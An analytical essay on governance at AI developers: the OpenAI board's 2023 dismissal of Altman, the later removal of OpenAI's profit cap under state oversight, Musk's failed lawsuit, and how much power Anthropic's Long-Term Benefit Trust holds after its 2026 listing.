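The directors mostly explained Altman's removal in terms of honesty. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour that concerned Altman's candour and resistance to oversight (CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026)). The New York Times, however, concluded after Altman's return that "AI belongs to the capitalists now" (quoted in TIME). On that reading, a board concerned about safety tried and failed to restrain a company focused on money.

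Toner and McCauley learned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT when they saw screenshots of it on Twitter. McCauley found it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. According to GeekWire, Altman responded that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about the release itself.

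Murati, whose screenshots filled the memo, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News.

One accusation was directly about safety. Sutskever alleged in his memo that Altman had misled Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before the company's safety board. When lawyers questioned him, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or whether Altman had opposed it. He had relied on Murati and had not spoken to the company lawyer whose opinion was in dispute. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

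After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the speed of OpenAI's work or its finances. The firm also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

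The review is fairly strong evidence that the directors were not trying to stop a particular dangerous product, but weaker evidence that Altman had done little wrong. OpenAI published only a summary (Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024)). Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, though Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. The summary clears the company's statements to investors, customers and business partners, but the directors had complained about what Altman told the board. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024)).

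Safety oversight at a company like OpenAI also depends on trust, because part-time directors cannot test a model themselves and learn about its dangers mainly from executives. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" at a time when the stakes for safety were about to rise (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of events.

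The employees had reasons besides money. The board had dismissed a popular leader without explaining why, and Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote that weekend of a "whole horde" of them expressing loyalty to Altman and Brockman. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling staff and saying there had been "an evil coup". Some employees may have signed, as Sutskever did, to save the company from collapse. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that even engineers who worry about AI's risks want to work on the most advanced systems, and after Sunday night that probably meant following Altman.

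Nobody can tell from the letter how many people signed for the money, because loyalty and self-interest both gave staff a reason to sign. Microsoft's motives are clearer. Nadella testified that he wanted to protect the investment, and Courthouse News reports that he also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new AI company or going to Google or xAI. He proposed mostly general business leaders as new directors and said, "I didn't think the challenge was safety."

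The evidence supports the superstakeholder theory's claim about power better than its claim about profit. Whatever their motives, the staff and Microsoft could defeat the board because they could cripple the company. It is less certain that a desire for profit drove most of the staff. Toner and McCauley did later stress the profit motive, writing in The Economist in May 2024 that self-regulation would prove unenforceable "under the pressure of immense profit incentives".

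### Whether the dismissal made OpenAI less safe

Fried and Reiter think the directors did more harm than good. By their account, firing Altman nearly wiped out the investors and may well have left OpenAI less safe, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and several of the most safety-minded researchers, reportedly including Murati and Sutskever, later left to start competing companies.

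Some of what followed supports them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for the risks of very advanced AI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team and then, at the end of 2024, Campbell's team. Microsoft gained a non-voting board seat, which it later gave up.

But it's hard to say how much of this the dismissal caused. Campbell also testified that OpenAI had been turning from research towards products over the years she worked there. Sutskever said he left in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. And if the directors had done nothing, Altman would have stayed on as chief executive under a board that did not believe what he told it. Fried and Reiter's argument is strongest as a warning about timing, because the board used its main power once and lost, and only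 one of the four directors who had voted to use it stayed on the board.

### How far a better-prepared board could have prevailed

The directors made avoidable mistakes. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo named people who could confirm its claims, but he knew of no director who had spoken to them. WilmerHale likewise found that the board had acted without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. Nadella, who called the affair "amateur city", could not get a clear explanation from the directors.

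A better-prepared board could have checked the evidence, published some of it on the first day, and had ready a permanent successor whom the staff respected. It could also have waited until the share sale was complete, or promised that the sale would go ahead under the new chief executive, so that employees had less reason to see the dismissal as a threat to their savings.

Preparation might have changed Microsoft's response as well. Nadella testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join a competitor. Microsoft offered to hire the staff because it expected people to leave, and the offer made leaving easier. If most of the staff had accepted Altman's dismissal on Friday, Microsoft would have had much less reason to make the offer.

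The need for secrecy would have made all of this harder. Sutskever believed Altman would have stopped the discussions if he had learned of them, and each person the board consulted might have passed the news on. If the board had spoken to ten people and each had a 5 per cent chance of telling Altman, the chance of keeping the secret would have been only about 60 per cent. The board could have reduced this risk by hiring outside lawyers to question staff about its general concerns without mentioning a dismissal, though Altman might have guessed the purpose.

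With solid evidence and a credible successor, the board could probably have replaced its chief executive. Companies do this regularly, and a new leader can keep the business growing and the shares valuable. Holding back a profitable model for a year would have been much harder. The delay itself would have cost the staff money, however well the directors explained it, and Microsoft would have had the same reason to offer them jobs.

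## How OpenAI's limits on profit were rewritten, and who could object

OpenAI's investors had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board, either in 2023 or afterwards. Yet in the two years after Altman's return, they got the cap on their profits removed, mainly by attaching conditions to new funding. Very few people outside the company had the legal right to object.

| Date | Limit removed | What replaced it | Who pressed for it |
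| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2019 | The ban on paying profits to investors | A cap on each investor's return, at first 100 times the sum invested | OpenAI's leaders, who needed money for computing |
| December 2024 (plan) | The cap and the nonprofit's control | Ordinary shares in an independent PBC | OpenAI's leaders and new investors |
| May 2025 (revised plan) | The cap only | Ordinary shares in a PBC that the nonprofit controls | Two state attorneys general, former employees and other charities, who wanted the nonprofit to keep control |
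| October 2025 (completed) | The cap | Ordinary shares, including 26 per cent for the nonprofit, and written conditions on safety | Investors wanted the shares, and the attorneys general wanted the conditions |

### From a charity to a capped-profit company

An American charity may charge for its work but cannot pay out profits. OpenAI's founders accepted that rule in 2015 and wrote in its charter that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

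The founders soon doubted that donations would pay for enough computing power. Musk discussed a for-profit arm with them in 2017 and 2018 and bargained for a majority stake that would give him "unilateral control" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (2026)). The talks failed, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI has since argued that Musk never treated it as an independent nonprofit, citing his early 2017 request that it send a team to help with Tesla's self-driving software. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this account, but Musk's negotiations show that he did not object to profit in principle.

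In 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by its nonprofit, that could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower multiples for later investors. A first investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

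A cap can make investors more cautious because it limits how much they can gain from a risky plan. Suppose, hypothetically, that investors who put in $1 billion can receive at most $100 billion. A careful plan is certain to earn them $50 billion. A reckless plan has a one in five chance of earning them $1 trillion and otherwise ruins the company. Without the cap, they prefer the reckless plan, which is worth $200 billion on average. The cap reduces that average to $20 billion, so they prefer the careful plan.

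The cap has this effect only if it is low enough for investors to expect to reach it. A cap of 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment would be $1.3 trillion. All of OpenAI was worth $852 billion in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). With a 27 per cent share of the profits, Microsoft would have reached that cap only after OpenAI had paid out $4.8 trillion in total. A limit that high would hardly affect decisions about whether to release a model.

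Microsoft's actual cap was probably much lower. Press reports in 2023 said it could receive at most $92 billion, about seven times its investment and the same return it was aiming for early that year. When the cap was removed in October 2025, Microsoft valued its stake at about $135 billion. Under a $92 billion cap, the stake could not have been worth more than $92 billion, so if the reports were right, removing the cap was worth at least $43 billion to Microsoft.

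OpenAI had apparently begun to loosen the cap before abolishing it. Press reports from 2023 described a change that would raise the cap by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, the cap would double in about four years and be six times as high after ten.

### Money that depended on a new structure

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could ask for their money back if the company did not convert to a new structure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank led the next round, for up to $40 billion. SoftBank announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

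The nonprofit's directors could still lawfully refuse. But if they kept the old structure, OpenAI would give up $20 billion and might have to repay another $6.6 billion, much of which it would already have spent on computing. The two sums together are about twice OpenAI's revenue for 2025. The funding agreements therefore made it very hard for the directors to keep the cap, much as pressure from the staff had made it very hard for the board to keep Altman out in 2023.

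OpenAI's executives also wanted the conversion, so the investors may not have forced these terms on the company. A deadline in a funding agreement would have helped the executives persuade their own board. OpenAI published its plan in December 2024, explaining that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Under the plan, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health and education. The nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

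Former employees and other charities asked the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, to block the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Altman said it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", but that OpenAI's mission ruled this out (Fortune (2025)).

The revised plan still abolished the cap, and SoftBank still paid in full by the end of December 2025. The investors evidently cared more about unlimited profit than about removing the nonprofit. Anthropic's buyers made a similar choice in November 2026. Both cases support one part of Tallarita's argument, that investors avoid companies that limit their gains, but give less support to the idea that investors avoid companies they cannot control, at least during a boom.

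Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, had to agree separately because it held approval rights over changes to OpenAI's structure. Besides its 27 per cent stake, it obtained a promise that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of its computing services. It also won a change to an unusual clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under the earlier contract, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights to later technology by deciding that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The October 2025 terms removed the board's power to do this alone. An independent panel has to confirm any such declaration, and even if it does, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032.

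### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the restructuring for more than a year with help from outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for about a year and a half and then said his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan (Fortune (2025)). Both set conditions in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the most detail on these conditions.

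The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. The Foundation can also remove them, although the memorandum does not call that power "sole". The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or, with an exception for some acquisitions, create other shares that vote on directors. OpenAI can therefore sell a large share of the company on the stock market without giving the buyers any say in who runs it.

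When a decision concerns safety or security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than ordinary PBC law. If directors followed this rule honestly, they would weigh a catastrophe by its harm to the world rather than to the company, which would close the gap between the company's interest and the public's.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the company to go ahead. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see everything its directors receive. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, called the committee's powers and the mission-only rule "silver linings" (Obsolete's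 *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*).

How well the mission-only rule works depends on what counts as a safety issue. Holding back a model that could help build a weapon clearly counts. The directors could more easily treat the budget for safety research as a business matter and weigh it against profit. OpenAI made this kind of budget decision in 2023, when it promised a fifth of its computing power to the Superalignment team.

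Kolter's access to information has a similar weakness. As an observer on the company's board, he sees what its directors see, so he won't hear about a release if executives don't tell them. In 2022, the directors learned from screenshots on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released.

The overlap between the boards is a more basic problem. The Delaware conditions gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who don't sit on the PBC's board. OpenAI has kept to that minimum, and nine of the 11 Foundation directors sit on both boards. Most of the people who would have to overrule the company would therefore be overruling a board they belong to. California addresses this with annual training on how the directors' duties to the two bodies differ, provided by the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

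Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). The nonprofit board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023 was arguably one such case, though it failed. Fried and Reiter, who worry about the opposite danger, argue that the restructuring left the directors nearly as free as before to sacrifice investors' money, because the Foundation still appoints the whole board, can veto major transactions, and can block the company's actions on safety grounds. They would prefer a clause that lets a large majority of shareholders dismiss the people charged with protecting the mission.

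### Who can go to court

If OpenAI's directors released a dangerous model to meet a sales target, a member of the public could not sue them for neglecting the mission. She would lack standing, the legal right to bring that claim.

OpenAI's purpose is broad enough to benefit everyone, so under charity law no one person has a special claim to enforce it. If anyone could sue, a charity might spend its money fighting lawsuits from its critics. The law therefore leaves enforcement mainly to the state. In OpenAI's case, Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice identifies as "all of humanity".

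The attorneys general also answer to the voters of two states. The first condition in the California memorandum requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California, and the introduction emphasizes jobs and the billion dollars a year the company brings to the state's economy. An attorney general who sued to stop a profitable model would be acting against those interests.

Their powers are also weaker than a veto. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to sell control of the PBC, change its mission or give up its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the plan, but would have to persuade a court to stop it. OpenAI's senior staff must also meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the agreement lasts until both sides consent to end it. This is far more scrutiny than most companies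 face, but only the parties to the agreement can enforce it.

The PBC's duties to the public are even harder to enforce. Delaware's statute provides that directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. That leaves the shareholders, and the stake they need in order to sue depends on whether the company is listed:

- In a private company, they need at least 2 per cent of the shares, alone or together.
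- In a listed company, they need 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

At OpenAI's June 2026 value of $852 billion, the 2 per cent stake needed to sue is worth about $17 billion. Investors with that much money in the company have little reason to sue it for making too much profit. The Foundation owns enough shares, but it would be suing directors it appointed. Employees could pool their shares, though a lawsuit might reduce the value of their own savings.

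If OpenAI listed on a stock market, the value of shares needed to sue would fall from $17 billion to $2 million. A small charity could then buy enough shares to bring a claim. It would probably still lose under the business judgment rule, but the lawsuit might make internal documents public, as Musk's did.

OpenAI had still not gone public by early December 2026. In September, Altman ruled out an IPO that year, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). His explanation is plausible, since a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the danger. But Garfinkle wondered whether fears about the future were easier to discuss than present problems.

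Weak investor demand may also have contributed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company had hoped in September to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it expected.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court that August. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust, that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached it by turning the charity into a business, and that they had enriched themselves unjustly. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. By AI Law Wiki's account, he sought about $134 billion in damages and an order blocking the conversion. He also sought Altman's removal from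 the board.

After a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026)). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims as untimely. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (The American Bazaar).

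Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment, counted from when he knew, or with reasonable care should have known, about the harm. He filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, so the first claim was too late if he should have known before 5 August 2021, and the second if he should have known before 5 August 2022. A third cut-off, 14 November 2021, presumably applied to the claim against Microsoft, which he added later. He had discussed a for-profit arm in 2017 and 2018, which made it hard to argue that the change had surprised him.

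The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had been free to rewrite its structure, because the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped. The jury also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited his claim by trying to hire its employees for a rival (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

Time limits like these work badly against gradual change. A donor who objected to the 2019 company would have had to sue by about 2022, when OpenAI had little revenue and the cap was still in place. Donors who waited to see whether profit would become the priority risked losing the right to sue. But time limits also protect organisations from people who approve a change and object only after it succeeds, and OpenAI's lawyers portrayed Musk as one of them. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over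 charitable assets, so waiting is less risky for the state than for a donor.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, warning of "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult (Fortune, 2026). Appeals courts seldom overturn findings about what someone knew and when.

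Musk was also an awkward defender of the charity's purpose, because he owned a competing developer, xAI, and had bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI in 2025. But most donors could not afford three weeks of trial with a large team of lawyers, and someone rich and angry enough to bring such a case may well have a business reason for doing so.

### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation whose stated aim was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report (The Decoder). In May 2024, three months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, xAI gave up its benefit corporation status, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

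xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation with so little publicity that Fortune still listed it as one a year later. No nonprofit or trust had authority over xAI, so only its owners had to agree to the change.

It is hard to tell whether dropping its public benefit corporation status made xAI any less careful, because the status had required so little. OpenAI's restructuring is more informative. It took more than a year, two attorneys general had to agree not to oppose it, and OpenAI had to abandon part of the original plan. The main difference was that OpenAI's business had grown out of a charity, and the state supervises charitable property. Attorneys general have no comparable power over a developer that started as a business, even if it is a public benefit corporation.

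### The case for OpenAI's new structure

OpenAI's defenders argue that the restructuring strengthened the nonprofit. It kept control of the company, an agreement with a state now sets out its safety committee's powers, and its stake could make it one of the largest charities in the world. If OpenAI is valued at $852 billion, the nonprofit's 26 per cent stake is worth about $220 billion, roughly three times the endowment of the Gates Foundation. The nonprofit has said it will start by committing $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. Jennings defended the restructuring as a way for OpenAI to remain "a global innovator" with firmer guardrails.

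Whether the nonprofit got a good price for giving up the profit caps depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have limited investors and employees to a combined $1 trillion, a hypothetical figure, with everything above that going to the nonprofit. The table leaves out later share sales, which reduce the nonprofit's 26 per cent stake.

| Total OpenAI ever pays out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part at 26 per cent |
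| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these numbers, the Foundation does better under the new arrangement unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.35 trillion. It therefore gains if OpenAI becomes an ordinary giant company, but the public gives up most of the money if AI takes over much of the world's work, which is the outcome OpenAI designed the cap for. The Foundation would recover some of that money through a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

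The large stake also gives the mission guardians a reason to care about profit. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $22 billion. The directors wouldn't lose their own money, but a conscientious director might think of the medical research the $22 billion could have paid for. On a strict reading of the mission-only rule, the directors would have to ignore this loss, since the Foundation is a shareholder too, but they may find that hard in practice.

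The defence is strongest on control, because the final plan kept the nonprofit's control, which the first plan would have ended. Two public officials with the power to go to court brought this about, after former employees and charities pressed them to act. The charter alone had not been enough, and the nonprofit's board had backed the first plan. This fits Tallarita's view that private governance needs government backing.

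The Foundation can still give up control, because the California memorandum lets its board decide whether to surrender the Class N stock. An investor could offer money on the condition that it does, much as earlier investors did with the cap, and the attorney general would have 21 days to examine the deal. OpenAI may need such money. The market analyst Nate Elliott told O'Brien in June 2026 that the company seemed to be losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic, and that apart from a listing it "doesn't have a lot of other places to look" for capital.

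## What Anthropic's trust can and cannot stop

OpenAI's investors removed the cap on their profits by attaching conditions to money the company needed. Anthropic's investors started from a weaker position, because Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, before it raised most of its capital. The trust can now elect four of the company's seven directors. But its trustees cannot give orders to anyone who builds or sells a model, and since the listing in November 2026 they have shared control with the seven founders.

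### How long the trust has had a majority

Anthropic gave the trust control of board seats in stages, and Zinner dates its right to elect four directors to February 2026. In April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined three earlier appointees: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Jay Kreps, who ran a data software company. Kreps resigned in May. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) guesses that he left because of a conflict of interest. In October, loops urged the trust to fill the seat soon.

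The trust's appointees therefore outnumbered the other directors for only a few weeks in spring. After Kreps left, the board had three trust appointees and three other directors. The others were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. By leaving one seat empty, the trust gave Dario Amodei the deciding vote on most questions. The seat was still empty when Anthropic filed for its listing in late October.

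### What each class of share carries

Anthropic's filing describes five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's public benefit fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
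| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | None |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors, with a check on one seat | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without diluting the founders' 50.1 per cent. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their stock and still have a say in how the Class F share votes.

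The listing also changed who elects the three directors the trust does not elect. Before it, ordinary shareholders elected two, and investors with voting preferred stock elected one, probably Razavi. Now a general shareholder vote, which the founders control, fills all three seats. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked shareholders to approve founder control in advance. They evidently agreed, so the investors gave up their only guaranteed seat just as the company was becoming one of the most valuable in the world.

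### When shareholders want a faster release

If Anthropic held back a finished model for six months and its share price fell by a fifth, angry shareholders could propose new directors for the three seats in the general vote, but the founders would defeat them. The shareholders could also sue, but a court would almost certainly defer to a board that had studied the danger.

Shareholders can also refuse to supply more money, but this would take a long time to harm Anthropic. By Zinner's figures, Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion of what it raised, on top of the $131 billion it already had. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. Its cash would cover those commitments three times over, even without revenue. Most of its commitments fall due after that year, so Anthropic will probably need more capital, and investors will have more leverage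 then.

People inside the company would feel a lower share price sooner. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so a fall of a fifth would cost each of them about $4 billion on paper. Their pledge to give away 80 per cent of their stock would cut the personal loss to about $800 million. Employees have made no such joint pledge, and they can move to a competitor.

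Public investors would gain real influence if the founders could not agree on how to vote the Class F share. That decision takes a majority of the founders, which means four while all seven remain. Without a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shares, so whichever side had most of those shares would choose the three directors. A dispute over whether a model was safe could easily divide the founders, and shareholders who mostly want the model released would then choose the directors.

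### When the trust wants to replace a director

The trust can dismiss and replace three of its four directors without anyone's permission. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a report by TechCrunch, describes a different procedure for the remaining seat, which Anthropic calls "designated":

1. The trust nominates someone for the seat, or dismisses the person in it without alleging misconduct.
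2. The board's nominating committee approves the decision or refuses.
3. If the committee refuses, it can put the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the nominating committee that checks the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to appoint Amodei.

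The trust can freely choose three of the seven directors and the founders can fill three, so the director in the designated seat decides any dispute between them. If the founders and the committee oppose the trust's choice for that seat, the employees choose the director, and so decide which side has the majority. This is presumably why Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

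The trustees could reduce this risk by filling the seat with somebody who would stand up to management. Four directors who agreed with the trust might also be able to change the committee's members, since boards normally choose their own committees. The trustees are in a much weaker position if they wait until a dispute has started.

OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 and won by threatening to leave. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic seems to have turned that sort of power into a formal right. Unlike a mass walkout, a vote lets staff reject one director without wrecking the company, and it makes the trustees explain themselves before they act. It also lets staff side with the trust against their own managers, which is difficult when a petition is organised around a popular chief executive.

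How employees would vote depends partly on how much stock they own. In the illustrative release that earned $50 billion at a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, only people with more than about $300,000 of stock had a selfish reason to vote for it. If each employee has an equal vote, recruits with small holdings could outvote colleagues who have grown rich. If votes are weighted by seniority or shareholding, the result would lean towards release.

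Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worry about AI, so money may not decide whether they side with the trust. Loyalty could still work against it, because employees know the founders and see them at work, while most have probably never met a trustee.

### When founders and trustees disagree about a dangerous model

A trustee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release cannot block its release herself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can give advice and ask the directors they elected to overrule the chief executive. If those directors refuse, the trust can replace them, but the model may already be released by then.

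The table shows how the board's vote would go if the three directors elected by the founders all wanted to release the model.

| The trust's four seats | Votes for delay and release | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four directors want to delay | 4 to 3 | The board can stop the release |
| Three want to delay and one seat is empty | 3 to 3 | The chief executive decides, if the tie-break from before the listing still applies |
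| Three want to delay and the designated director does not | 3 to 4 | The release goes ahead, and the employees may decide whether the trust can replace that director |

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, says the trust can block important decisions. The trust seems to exercise most of that power through its directors. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required the company to warn the trust before certain steps. As examples, loops gives transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares, but not an ordinary product launch. A warning gives the trustees time to call their directors.

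Anthropic's safety policy gives the trustees one direct veto, over decisions that rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risk anyway. In a close race, management would be most likely to use that argument, so the veto could matter a great deal. But Anthropic can rewrite the policy, as it did when it removed the promise to pause.

Even a vote of four to three would not end the dispute. The founders could resign, and many researchers might follow them. If five of the seven founders left the company that holds the Class F share, the share would expire after 90 days, and public shareholders would start electing the three seats. The trust would keep its board majority, but like OpenAI's directors in 2023, it could have full legal control of a company whose best people were working somewhere else.

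### Who the trustees are and what they know

The trust has five seats, and Lichtenberg counted four trustees in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was previously a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. Christopher Stubbs, the latest appointee, helped discover that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. Kahn (2026) reported his appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, five days before Anthropic filed for its listing.

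Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and that description is fair. Anthropic told investors that its trustees have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four has made a career of it. Paul Christiano, a founding trustee who had made AI safety his career, left in 2024. Narasimhan and Liddell, the members of the board's safety and risk committee in October, have not made careers in AI safety either.

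The trustees' main job is to choose directors and judge their performance. A former central banker has more experience of that than most AI researchers, and also of making unpopular decisions under pressure from investors. Trustees can ask specialists about a model's dangers, but they would need to know enough to notice when the specialists disagree with management, and to be sure that management had shown them the worst results.

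Turnover makes it harder to build that knowledge. Shah is the only founding trustee left. When Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, two of the others, stepped down, Anthropic credited them with helping to establish the trust's role in governance. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former judge, joined then but was no longer a trustee by October. As a result, three of the four trustees who would have to oppose the founders have had little time to learn how the company works.

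Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, and the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. The trust must notify the nominating committee of a candidate, so management learns of the choice in advance, but according to Zinner the committee cannot veto it. This arrangement keeps investors and executives from choosing trustees, but it also means that a trustee who displeases the others could soon lose her seat.

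The trustees reportedly helped limit the release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. That would be the best evidence so far that they influence what Anthropic sells. But Anthropic's managers adopted the restriction as their own, so it is unknown whether the trustees could have imposed it on managers who disagreed.

### The clause that could end the trust

Anthropic already has the removal clause that Fried and Reiter would like OpenAI to have. They report that a supermajority of stockholders can end the trust, and the Financial Times has put the threshold at 85 per cent. For years outsiders could not check this because the trust agreement was private. In early October, loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust. Shareholders could convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent, and loops concluded that any way of dismantling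 the trust must be in the trust agreement.

The clause was still there when Anthropic filed for its listing. According to 凤凰网's account of the October filing, the trust will outlast the founders' control and continue until 85 per cent of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until the trust decides to withdraw and the board approves. Anthropic amended the filing before it sold any shares, so the exact terms may have changed.

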